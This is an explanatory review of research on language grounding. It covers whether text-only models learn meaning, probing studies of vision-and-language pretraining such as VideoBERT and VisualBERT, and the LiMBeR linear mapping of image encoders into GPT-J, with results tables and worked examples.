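# LUNAR Lab research on linking vision and language representations

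## What did the researchers want to find out?

Ellie Pavlick, who works in computer science and linguistics, leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab at Brown University. Pavlick describes the lab's aim as finding out how language works and building computer models that understand it as people do.

Much of the lab's work concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next or missing words in a passage. Many of these models are trained only on text. They can produce the sentence "elephants are bigger than mice" without ever having been shown an elephant or a picture of one. The researchers wanted to know whether such a model can learn anything about the things that words refer to. The connection between words and those things is called grounding, and two of the lab's papers investigate it. In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve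 Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) studied how training on images as well as text affects a model's grasp of words. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) studied whether a text-only model already organises concepts much as an image model does.

Both papers study representations, which are the lists of numbers (vectors) that a model uses to encode words, sentences or images. Words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors, so "coconut" may be near "mango" and far from "Tuesday". Everyone in this dispute accepts that a model can learn this much from text, but they disagree about whether it amounts to meaning.

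### The argument that text is not enough

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known case against text-only learning in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page or sounds, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and the intent a speaker uses it to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A text corpus contains the expressions but not the intents, so on this view a model can't learn how the two pair up, however much text it is trained on.

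They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands chat over an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps the line. It learns the statistics of their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can only reply with stock praise. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer.

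A less famous example in the same paper is closer to what the lab later tested. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and a huge set of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Someone shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair. Their point is that the training data lack the link between text and photographs that the question requires. They do accept that text-only models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

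Computer code often contains tests, lines which assert that one expression equals another, and these reveal information about what the code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could work out from such information. They let an idealised learner ask, as often as it liked, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that makes it possible to tell whether any two are equal in any given context.

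This works for languages in which every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues call this property strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the target expression, then represents the target by that string's position in the order. Expressions with the same value therefore get the same number.

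It fails when values depend on context. For example, each program in a family of small programs might check whether some number n is smaller than a hidden number m, which may be infinite. The learner wants to know whether the check is true for every n. If it tries finitely many values and gets "true" every time, m could still be infinite or just one more than the largest n tried, so no finite number of checks settles the question.

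It is less clear how much this result counts against real language models. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, and their standard of success allows no errors, a stricter standard than anyone applies to human speakers. The lab's own papers disagree about what the theorem supports. Yun and colleagues cite it for the claim that text alone cannot yield the right conceptual structure, while a paper by Roma Patel and Pavlick cites it for the possibility that it can. A different half of the theorem supports each position. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found that trained models could compare and evaluate expressions in a strongly transparent logic language, but did substantially worse when the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same.

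A newer limit comes from Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. Their example, from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "bring me the slab". Write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context. H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much one thing tells you about another:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

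The left side is how unsure a listener remains after hearing only the words. The right side adds the doubt that would remain even with full context to the doubt that only context could remove. Cheng and Cotterell prove that this total limits how often anyone can recover the intended meaning from a representation of the words, however much text went into producing it. The limit applies equally to a person who reads the utterance without context. It concerns what a speaker meant on one occasion, so a model could constantly be subject to it and still place "red" and "orange" correctly relative to "blue".

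### Evidence from colours and directions

Several philosophers and linguists reject the premise that meaning needs direct contact with things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of their arguments. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and point out that nobody perceives justice or a prime number. Mandelkern and Linzen note that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community whose words have a history of use. They suggest that language models may inherit reference in the same way. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

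In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) treats the dispute as an empirical question that is still "anybody's game". She argues that text-only models can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, and says she chose this side partly because it seemed to be the minority opinion among people who work closest to the question. In her view, inspecting the models' representations would settle the dispute.

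The lab already had some evidence from behaviour. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-only model that learns what a few words in a domain refer to can work out the rest. They typed out small grids of zeros containing a single 1, whose position stood for a word such as "left" or "northeast". For colours, they used 367 names, each with its RGB code (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue), from a dataset in Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*. The prompt contained 20 worked examples for the grids or 60 to 70 for the colours, and the model then had to name a new case. Its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, did not change.

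The web has many tables that match colour names to RGB codes, so a model might have memorised them. To test for this, Patel and Pavlick built rotated worlds, where every direction turns by 90 degrees or all the colours rotate together in RGB space. A model that has learned how the directions or colours relate should still cope, just as a person who is told that east is "north" can work out that west is "south". It should fail in a random world, where names are assigned to points arbitrarily and the relations no longer hold.

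The table shows the share of first answers that were correct for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The last column shows the score from guessing among the domain's words.

| What the model had to name | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spatial words in new grids | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Known compass directions in new grids | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
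| Compass directions from an unseen region | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Colours from an unseen region | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Unseen colours picked at random | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| "Northeast" etc., after only the four basic directions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Rotation barely lowers GPT-3's performance, but randomisation lowers it a lot, as one would expect from a model that uses relations. Elimination does not explain this pattern either, because ruling out the directions already shown, such as north, east and northeast, when asked about a new one would work equally well in the random world, where GPT-3 scored 0.08. Its mistakes were also often close to the right answer, such as "wine" for dark red.

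The scores are still modest, and the marking was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". When Patel and Pavlick required an exact match, the score for randomly chosen colours fell from 0.42 to 0.19. After seeing only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 could not combine them into "northeast". The four smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly did about as well as guessing on the grids. No models between these and GPT-3 in size were tested, so it is unclear at what size the ability begins.

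Bender and Koller could accept all of this. The examples in the prompt link words to a stand-in for the world, and they never denied that a model might learn meaning once it has such a link. Patel and Pavlick call it indisputable that text alone does not ground a model's concepts, but their experiment puts in doubt how much is missing. If a model already learns from text how the concepts in a domain relate to each other, a few examples may be enough to connect those concepts to the world.

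They pointed out another gap themselves. Their "world" was also text, made up of grids and RGB codes typed out as characters. They doubted that typed numbers could carry anything as rich as a vision model's output, and suggested adapting language models to accept input other than text.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Yun and colleagues asked whether training with images or video improves a model's representations of words. They compared models trained on text paired with images or video to models trained on the same text alone, and tested both on text alone. One of their main tools is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's representations. For example, a probe might be given the vector for "knife" from a sentence about a sharp knife and have to recover the word "sharp". If it succeeds, theVECTOR contains that information, though the model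 may not use it.

Merullo and colleagues asked whether text models and image models, trained separately, already organise concepts in similar ways. There are reasons to think they might. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises Søgaard's argument that text can probably teach reference because patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and across modalities such as text and vision. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes a related view in which text and images are different shadows of one world, so a strong enough model could recover the same structure from either.

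To test this, Merullo and colleagues connected a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns an image into one or more vectors. They froze both models, meaning that their parameters did not change, and trained only a small connecting piece between them. They did this because a model that keeps training can learn to handle images along the way. With both models frozen, any similarity between their representations that the connecting piece uses must have existed beforehand.

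Answering one of the two questions does not settle the other. Suppose that adding pictures did not improve the vector for "knife". The model might already have learned from text everything about knives that the tests measure, which would fit well with text and image models being alike. Or the training method might have been bad at getting visual information into word vectors, in which case the result would not show whether the models are alike. Even if two models arranged animals in much the same way, the image model might still hold details of shape and texture that no text supplies, so adding images could help quite a lot.

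### What a linear map can and cannot do

The connecting piece in Merullo and colleagues' work is a linear map, the multiplication of a vector by a fixed matrix:

$$y = Wx$$

Here x is a vector from the image encoder, y is the vector that goes into the language model where a word's vector would normally go, and W is a grid of numbers learned during training. The real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to see how it works.

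Imagine an encoder whose first number tracks how large an animal is and whose second tracks how grey it is. An elephant comes out as (3, 1) and a mouse as (1, 1). Now take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0\cdot 3 - 2\cdot 1 \\ 1\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This W turns every vector a quarter circle anticlockwise and then doubles its first entry. The mouse's vector becomes (−2, 1). The second entry is now size, and the first is greyness, doubled and with its sign flipped. If the language model stores size and greyness this way, W has translated between the two models.

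W applies the same rule to every image. Elephant and mouse differ by (2, 0) before the map and by (0, 2) after it, and the same is true of any other two animals that start (2, 0) apart. The map also cannot bend the space. If it sends (1, 0) to 1 and (0, 1) to 1, it must send (1, 1) to 2, whereas a more flexible function could send (1, 1) to 0 or anywhere else. Merullo and colleagues kept the connection this simple because a large nonlinear network could do much of the translating itself, so its success would reveal less about the two models it connects.

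A linear map can also throw information away. Replace W with

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and greyness disappears. The elephant at (3, 1) and a brown bear at (3, 0) both end up at (3, 0).

W cannot add a distinction that the encoder didn't make. A rhinoceros is also large and grey, and if this encoder gives it (3, 1) as well, then Wx is the same for the rhinoceros and the elephant, whatever numbers W contains. The language model then receives identical input for both, and any difference in what it writes about them is due to chance.

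## Does training on images improve a model's grasp of word meanings?

Yun and colleagues compared two models trained on text and pictures, VideoBERT and VisualBERT, with text-only counterparts on tasks without pictures. Both models extend BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that learns by predicting hidden words. VideoBERT was trained on about 300,000 YouTube cooking videos. Its developers cut the videos into 1.5-second segments and grouped segments with similar visual features. Each group's label served as a "visual word", and the model received a string of these with a transcript of the cook's speech. VisualBERT was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. It received the captions together with vectors for regions of the photograph. Both models were trained to predict hidden words and to predict whether the text and pictures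 belonged together.

The text-only counterparts learned from the same transcripts and captions and had the same number of parameters, 125 million in the VideoBERT pair and 109 million in the VisualBERT pair. A transcript of someone cooking can teach a model about kitchens without any video, so comparing VideoBERT with ordinary BERT would not have separated the effect of the videos from the effect of the transcripts.

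### Physical common sense

The first test used PIQA, a set of questions about how to do everyday things. Each question gives a goal, such as removing the gloss from furniture, and two possible solutions, such as rubbing it with steel wool or with a cotton ball. Yun and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to pick the right solution. The first two, a linear probe and a small nonlinear network (an MLP), left the model frozen. The third also retrained the model's last layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

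| Probe | Ordinary BERT | VideoBERT, text only | VideoBERT, with video | VisualBERT, text only | VisualBERT, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.43 | 57.87 | 58.51 | 54.81 | 55.83 |
| MLP | 57.98 | 58.97 | 58.56 | 56.81 | 59.10 |
| Last layer retrained | 60.12 | 62.35 | 63.66 | 58.63 | 61.66 |

Yun and colleagues call the gains consistent but marginal. "Consistent" is slightly too strong, because VideoBERT did worse with video than without it under the MLP probe. Its gain of 1.31 points in the bottom row is about as large as the standard deviation across five runs. VisualBERT's gain of 3.03 points is more convincing. Training with images still gave higher scores when the researchers varied the batch size and learning rate, usually by two to four points.

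The choice of text seems to have mattered at least as much as the video. A model trained only on cooking transcripts scored 62.35, and its lead over ordinary BERT was larger than VideoBERT's lead over it.

Training on pictures helped a little more on questions where the two solutions differ by only one or two words, so that the answer may depend on what a single object is like. But when Yun and colleagues read the errors, they found no pattern that separated the two kinds of model, even among the cooking questions. All the scores are also fairly close to 50. The models could do little of the task with or without that training, so it is a poor test of whether pictures help.

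### Sentence structure and sharp knives

The second test measured whether the representations capture who did what in a sentence. For example, one task was to recognize that "apples" and "them" refer to the same thing in "After the apples are chopped, put them in the bowl", and another was to identify the relation between the apples and the bowl. Yun and colleagues report four such tasks for each pair of models, and the visual model scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The margins were about half a point, such as 65.83 against 66.37 for VideoBERT on relations, and the researchers do not treat them as meaningful. Ordinary BERT beat both versions of VisualBERT on all four tasks, probably because photo captions are so unlike the news and web text in the tests.

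The third test comes closest to testing lexical grounding. Yun and colleagues searched the how-to site WikiHow for phrases that join a noun to an adjective for a visible property, such as "sharp knife". The phrases yielded 11,970 noun vectors, covering 48 nouns and 62 adjectives. If a model represents sharp knives differently from dull ones, its vectors for "knife" should fall into groups that match the adjectives.

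To check this, the researchers ran a clustering algorithm on each noun's vectors, without using the adjectives, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the clusters matched the adjectives. Training on video lowered VideoBERT's score from 0.693 to 0.670, while training on images raised VisualBERT's from 0.537 to 0.558. Both changes are about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the adjective from the noun's vector. Its accuracy was 0.992 without video and 0.993 with it for VideoBERT, and 0.984 without images and 0.982 with them for VisualBERT.

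The probe result is weak evidence either way, because a model that already scores 0.99 has almost no room to improve. The probe may also not be testing word meaning. The adjective is in the sentence, and models like BERT mix information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. A probe could therefore recover "sharp" from the vector for "knife" even if the model did not encode how a sharp knife differs from a dull one.

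One result in the appendix hints that the ceiling may have obscured a difference between the models. Yun and colleagues also trained a VideoBERT pair with a rule that hid common cooking words much more often. The text-only model then reached a probe accuracy of 0.964 and the version with video reached 0.973, a gap several times the variation between runs. The effect is small, though, and the text-only model had slightly better clustering scores.

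Yun and colleagues say there are good arguments that general-purpose language representations need grounding, but that the methods of the time had not yet produced the benefit. Those methods mostly added pictures to architectures designed for text, and the training data often came from narrow domains. The researchers would have preferred to train on pictures and text as varied as their tests, but no such dataset existed.

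### Does the result hold for larger models?

Most later vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input, are built from trained language models. Developers attach an image encoder and continue training, often changing the language model's parameters too. Researchers can then compare the VLM with the language model it came from. This comparison is convenient, but it is a weaker control than the one in the 2021 study because the VLM was also trained on extra captions, questions and answers. Any improvement may come from that extra text.

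*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares vision-language models (VLMs) with their text-only originals on 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. The questions include which fruit has the roughest skin and whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The VLM scored higher in all four pairs of models, which ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but by only 2.32 points on average. The largest pair scored 62.32 without image training and 63.89 with it, while people scored 86.

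Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's vector for a sensory word is closer to a synonym than to an antonym, for example whether "small" is closer to "little" than to "big". VLMs mostly did about as well as their text-only originals or worse, which Yang and colleagues say agrees with the 2021 result. However, CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, had the best score of any model on visual words, 75.37 against 70.44 for BERT, though it did much worse than BERT on words for the other senses. CLIP has no text-only original in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the images.

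*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tests models on a task that pictures ought to help with. The task uses short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines shuffled. A model must count the shapes of each kind, either from the finished picture or from the code alone. The paper compares the VLMs Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral with the language models they came from. Both VLMs did well with the picture, but with only the code they did far worse, and no better than the text-only models. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not change this. Probes detected no more visual structure in the VLMs' representations of the code than in those of the text-only models.

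Singh and colleagues tested whether the text-only models had already learned all the visual structure that a language model can hold. They made two copies of a smaller Qwen2.5-VL. One copy received the picture, and they trained the other to produce the same internal vectors from the code, without ever mentioning counting. Afterwards, the second copy counted shapes from code better than either the original VLM or the text-only model. This was true even for drawings with up to eight shapes, though the copy had trained on drawings with at most four.

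So there was more to learn than ordinary image training had taught. However, the evidence covers a single artificial task. The improved copy had also trained on many similar programs, unlike the models it was compared with, which may explain some of its gain.

### Knowing that a dog is a mammal, and using it

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found a clearer benefit. They turned annotated photographs into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions that require knowing which category a thing belongs to. For example, given a description of a dog on a surfboard, a model might be asked whether the scene contains any mammals. It got credit only if it also answered correctly when asked about four wrong categories, such as "fruits". The VLM beat the text-only model it was built from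 in six of seven pairs, even though the test included no pictures.

To test whether the VLMs had learned more about categories, Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well. The researchers also measured how similar each model's vectors for different concepts are to one another, and compared these similarities within each pair. The correlations were 0.95 or higher, so image training had barely changed them.

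The difference appeared when the models processed a whole question. Qin and colleagues found that, in the Qwen2.5 pair, the VLM's representations separated questions with a correct category from those with a wrong one more cleanly than the text-only model's did. They conclude that image training helps a model use what it already knows about categories.

Extra practice at answering questions about scenes could produce the same pattern. Three of the seven VLMs had trained on the dataset the questions came from. But this practice can't be the whole explanation, because the two VLMs with the clearest advantage had not trained on that dataset. Qin and colleagues also found that the Qwen VLM did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines, and that this link was much weaker in the text-only model. This is some evidence that the images themselves matter, but the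 researchers call it preliminary and say their analyses do not establish causes.

### When pictures do help

Images make more difference when a model is trained on very little text. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned images. They trained some on the captions alone and others to link each image to single words from its caption, so the second group had no information about which words occur together.

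With little data, the models that linked images to single words were better than caption-only models at judging how related two words are and at predicting features, such as that elephants are large. The advantage was mainly for concrete words. They were worse at relating verbs, perhaps because a still photograph shows little of an action. With the largest dataset, about 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the caption-only models did as well or better. Zhuang and colleagues note that the benefit appears only with datasets that are small even by the standards of human learning. *Language with Vision* (2022) likewise found that pictures substantially improve word vectors learned from small collections of text, but that models with access to vast amounts of text do not need them.

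Zhuang and colleagues also trained models on images with full captions, and most of the benefit disappeared. One kind of model did worse than it had with only single words. Another made almost the same judgements about words as a model trained without images. The surrounding words seem to provide so much information that models trained in these ways rely on them and make little use of the picture.

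This may help explain the VisualBERT result. VisualBERT was trained on full captions, and it started from BERT, which had already been trained on billions of words. Zhuang and colleagues would expect images to add least in roughly this situation.

The strongest recent evidence on the other side concerns what happens inside the models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, took the average vector for text and the average vector for images in a model, and computed the direction v that runs from one to the other. While the model worked on a text-only task, they removed that direction from its internal vectors:

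$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here h is an internal vector and v has length 1. The subtraction removes the part of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

Removing this direction from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task that involves following written directions. Accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had as large an effect. In LLaMA-7B, which Zhang and colleagues used as the matching text-only model, removing the same direction lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points on the task with written directions. Image training seems to have given Chameleon something it uses to reason about space, even when no image is present.

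That does not mean that Chameleon reasons about space better than it would have without images, since a model can come to depend on a new method that is no better than the old one. The effect also varies between models. In the Qwen family, the text-only models already depended considerably on the direction, and image training strengthened that dependence. Text may therefore have given those models much of their spatial structure, which would fit with Singh and colleagues seeing no improvement in Qwen2.5-VL.

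### Do these models have concepts such as "brown" and "spiky"?

A vision-language model that can recognise a durian might have learned what brown and spiky things look like, or only what durians look like. Two papers from Brown University, both co-written by Tian Yun and Chen Sun, test this and reach different answers.

In *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP and two other models on photographs of 200 bird species. CLIP can score how well any image matches any phrase, so they had it score each photograph against attributes that experts use to describe birds, such as bill shape. They then trained a linear classifier to name the species from these scores alone.

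When trained on all the training photographs, the classifier was right 52.6% of the time, so the scores clearly contain useful information. But they might be useful for the wrong reasons. Suppose CLIP gives a high score for "green" whenever there are leaves in the background. If red-winged blackbirds often sit among leaves, the classifier will learn to treat a high "green" score as a sign of a red-winged blackbird, and it will often be right.

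To detect this, Yun, Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's scores with the true attributes at test time and measured

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}\big(H_{\text{true}}(e_{\text{true}})\big) - \text{Acc}\big(H_{\text{CLIP}}(e_{\text{true}})\big)$$

Here e_true is the list of true attributes, H_true is a classifier trained on true attributes, and H_CLIP is one trained on CLIP's scores. If CLIP's scores for "green" reflect whether a bird is green, the two classifiers should have learned similar rules and Δ should be small. H_true got 98.0% and H_CLIP got 8.0%, so Δ was 90 points. H_CLIP did much worse with the true attributes than with CLIP's scores, which may be partly because it had learned from graded scores and now received ones and zeros. But its weights also looked wrong, since no species had all of its largest weights on its true attributes.

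Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* that this was an unfair test of CLIP, because phrases written for bird experts, such as "crested head pattern", are unlike the captions it learned from. CLIP might recognise a crest if it were described differently.

Zang and colleagues also think that some more favourable results were overstated. In one popular method, a language model writes descriptions of each category, and CLIP compares the photograph with phrases like "California gull, which has gray back and wings". This method was 63.5% accurate on the bird photographs. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer fitted the birds only lowered accuracy to 62.1%. Keeping the right descriptions but removing the names lowered it to 5.3%, so CLIP had mostly been relying on the names.

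Zang and colleagues' method leaves the names out and chooses concepts that CLIP can recognise. A language model proposes visual concepts for objects mentioned in three million image captions. The method then keeps the concepts for which CLIP's scores best match the language model's labels of which objects have them. On the bird photographs, a classifier using these concepts reached 83.4% accuracy. When Zang and colleagues replaced CLIP's scores with the "true" concepts, as in the earlier study, accuracy was 44.6%. With randomly chosen concepts from the language model's proposals, it was 3.6%.

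The 8.0% and 44.6% figures measure different things. In the earlier study, people labelled the birds' attributes, whereas in the later one a language model decided which concepts were true of each species. Zang and colleagues also used a larger version of CLIP, and part of their method retrains its last layer to bring images and concepts into closer agreement. The most important difference is that the earlier study fixed its list of concepts in advance, while the later one searched for concepts on which CLIP does well. Both results can be right, because CLIP can recognise many simple visual features that are not necessarily the ones an expert would use to tell birds apart.

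## Can a text-only language model use image features through a linear map?

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. They connected it to an image encoder with a method they call LiMBeR, for "Linearly Mapping Between Representation spaces". With the best encoders, GPT-J's captions scored as well as those of a similar system with many more trained parts.

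### From photograph to caption

When CLIP is the encoder, it turns a photograph into a 12 by 12 grid of vectors, each with 3,072 numbers. Laid end to end, the grid is a sequence of 144 vectors. GPT-J's word vectors have 4,096 numbers, so LiMBeR multiplies each image vector by a matrix that changes its length:

$$y_j = W x_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 144$$

W has 4,096 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 12.6 million weights, which is 0.2% of the number in GPT-J. The same matrix multiplies each of the 144 vectors. The resulting vectors go into GPT-J before any text, as an image prompt, and don't have to match the vector of any real word.

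GPT-J then predicts a caption one token at a time. Training adjusts W to make the real caption more probable, which means reducing

$$L(W) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\,(t_i \mid Wx_1, \dots, Wx_{144},\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here t₁ to t_m are the tokens of the real caption, and p is the probability GPT-J gives each one. The errors in GPT-J's predictions determine how W should change.

The researchers trained the linear map on Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned images. Training ran for 15,000 steps of 2,048 image-caption pairs each, or about ten passes through the data. To test the map, the researchers gave GPT-J an image prompt followed by "A picture of" and let it continue the text.

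### What LiMBeR removes from earlier systems

LiMBeR simplifies two earlier systems. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) introduced one of them, Frozen, in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They left a 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trained an image encoder from scratch, with a linear map that produced two vectors per image. When shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers. Its training captions, from Conceptual Captions, replace proper names with general words such as "person", so that fact must have come from the language model's training on text.

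Despite the system's name, only its language model was frozen. The encoder learned from the language model's errors, so it could adapt its vectors to that model.

The other system, MAGMA (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021), combines GPT-J with CLIP. It keeps GPT-J's weights fixed but inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, between GPT-J's layers. It also trains CLIP further. LiMBeR has no adapters and does not train the image encoder.

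### Encoders and controls

Merullo and colleagues chose three encoders trained with different amounts of language, which they call linguistic supervision. BEIT learned to predict hidden patches of images, without captions or labels. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a labelled image collection. Those categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. CLIP learned to match images with full captions.

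They also tested encoders with random parameters to see how well W and GPT-J could do when the encoder had learned nothing about images. To measure what further training would add, they tuned NF-ResNet50 along with W, as a stand-in for Frozen, and trained their own copy of MAGMA. They also had a "blind" model answer questions without any image.

The table gives the main results. CIDEr-D measures how well a caption's words match captions written by people, with more weight on informative words. CLIPScore uses a CLIP model to measure how well a caption fits the image. The last two columns give accuracy on questions about photographs, with either zero or four worked examples in the prompt.

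| System | COCO captions, CIDEr-D | COCO captions, CLIPScore | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 76.2 | 33.33 | 40.34 |
| BEIT, fine-tuned on classification | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| MAGMA, the researchers' copy | 47.5 | 75.3 | 24.62 | 41.51 |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 68.9 | 27.63 | 39.17 |
| NF-ResNet50, tuned with W | 35.3 | 69.7 | 27.15 | 39.18 |
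| BEIT | 22.3 | 63.6 | 24.92 | 31.72 |
| BEIT, random | 5.2 | 48.8 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet50, random | 4.8 | 49.5 | 25.34 | 37.43 |
| Blind | – | – | 20.60 | 36.99 |

The captions show that information about the images reaches GPT-J. Even BEIT scored 22.3, while the random encoders scored about 5. W could have learned what captions are usually like from the training captions, but this would explain little of BEIT's score, because W could have learned the same thing with the random encoders.

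Tuning the encoder made almost no difference to NF-ResNet50, and MAGMA did worse than frozen CLIP on captions. This is a fairly weak test of tuning, though. The learning rate for the encoders was 400 times lower than the one for W, so the encoders may not have changed much.

The question-answering scores are harder to interpret. Without examples, CLIP beat the blind model by almost 13 points, but a random encoder also beat the blind model by almost 5. A trained image prompt may help GPT-J produce short answers even when it carries little information about the picture, so the random encoder is a fairer baseline. CLIP beat the random encoder by 8 points without examples and by about 3 with four examples.

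### Naming and counting

The averages hide large differences between kinds of question. These are some of the four-example scores from the appendix:

| Question begins | Blind | NF-ResNet50 | BEIT | CLIP | MAGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what animal is" | 10.2 | 28.6 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 56.1 |
| "what sport is" | 22.0 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 67.6 | 63.4 |
| "what room is" | 15.0 | 39.3 | 24.0 | 65.9 | 62.9 |
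| "how many" | 33.6 | 34.8 | 18.8 | 23.3 | 32.0 |
| "is there" | 62.4 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 64.6 |

CLIP's image prompts helped GPT-J a great deal when it had to name something, but made it worse than the blind model at counting and at many yes-or-no questions. The gains in naming add little to the average because the test set has only 833 questions that begin with "what animal is", compared with 20,462 that begin with "how many". Merullo and colleagues noticed no significant pattern in these results, apart from a possible advantage for NF-ResNet50 in counting.

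The image prompts seem to have interfered with GPT-J's answers, since missing information cannot fully explain a score below the blind model's. If an image prompt contained nothing about how many dogs were in a picture, GPT-J could still answer with a common number, as the blind model presumably did.

One possible cause is the length of the image prompts. NF-ResNet50 supplies 2 vectors per image, CLIP 144 and BEIT 196. A prompt with four examples and a question contains five images, so it has 10 image vectors with NF-ResNet50, 720 with CLIP and 980 with BEIT. So many unfamiliar vectors in a row could make it harder for GPT-J to follow the examples. BEIT's accuracy fell from 34.35 with one example to 31.72 with four, while NF-ResNet50's rose. MAGMA's image prompts are as long as CLIP's, but its scores held up much better, perhaps because its adapters let GPT-J adjust.

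Nobody has tested this explanation. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for prompt length because they lacked the computing power. They argue that length should not matter much, since Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, who developed Frozen, found only small differences between lengths. But those tests covered only 1, 2 and 4 vectors. Eichenberg and colleagues had already warned that prompt length could distort comparisons between encoders.

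BEIT beat the blind model by almost 15 points on questions about sports, so its average of 31.72 is poor evidence that its image prompts contain nothing useful for answering questions.

### Which animal is it?

Merullo and colleagues tested what kinds of information pass through the linear map by having GPT-J caption 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal from the Animals with Attributes 2 dataset. They counted a caption as correct if it named the animal. On average, 59% of captions were correct with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with a random encoder.

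These figures are probably too low. The researchers checked captions one word at a time, so a caption that mentioned a "polar bear" may well have counted as wrong. Six animals with two-word names, including the polar bear and the blue whale, scored zero with every encoder.

BEIT's mistakes are central to the paper's argument, which is that they tend to be similar animals and so must reflect something GPT-J received about the picture. To measure similarity, the researchers used the Wu-Palmer score, which depends on where two words sit in WordNet:

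$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{2\,d(c)}{d(a) + d(b)}$$

Here d is a word's depth below the top of the hierarchy, and c is the most specific category that contains both a and b. Identical words score 1. When a caption failed to name the right animal, its closest word scored 0.80 on average with BEIT, 0.81 with NF-ResNet50 and 0.79 with CLIP.

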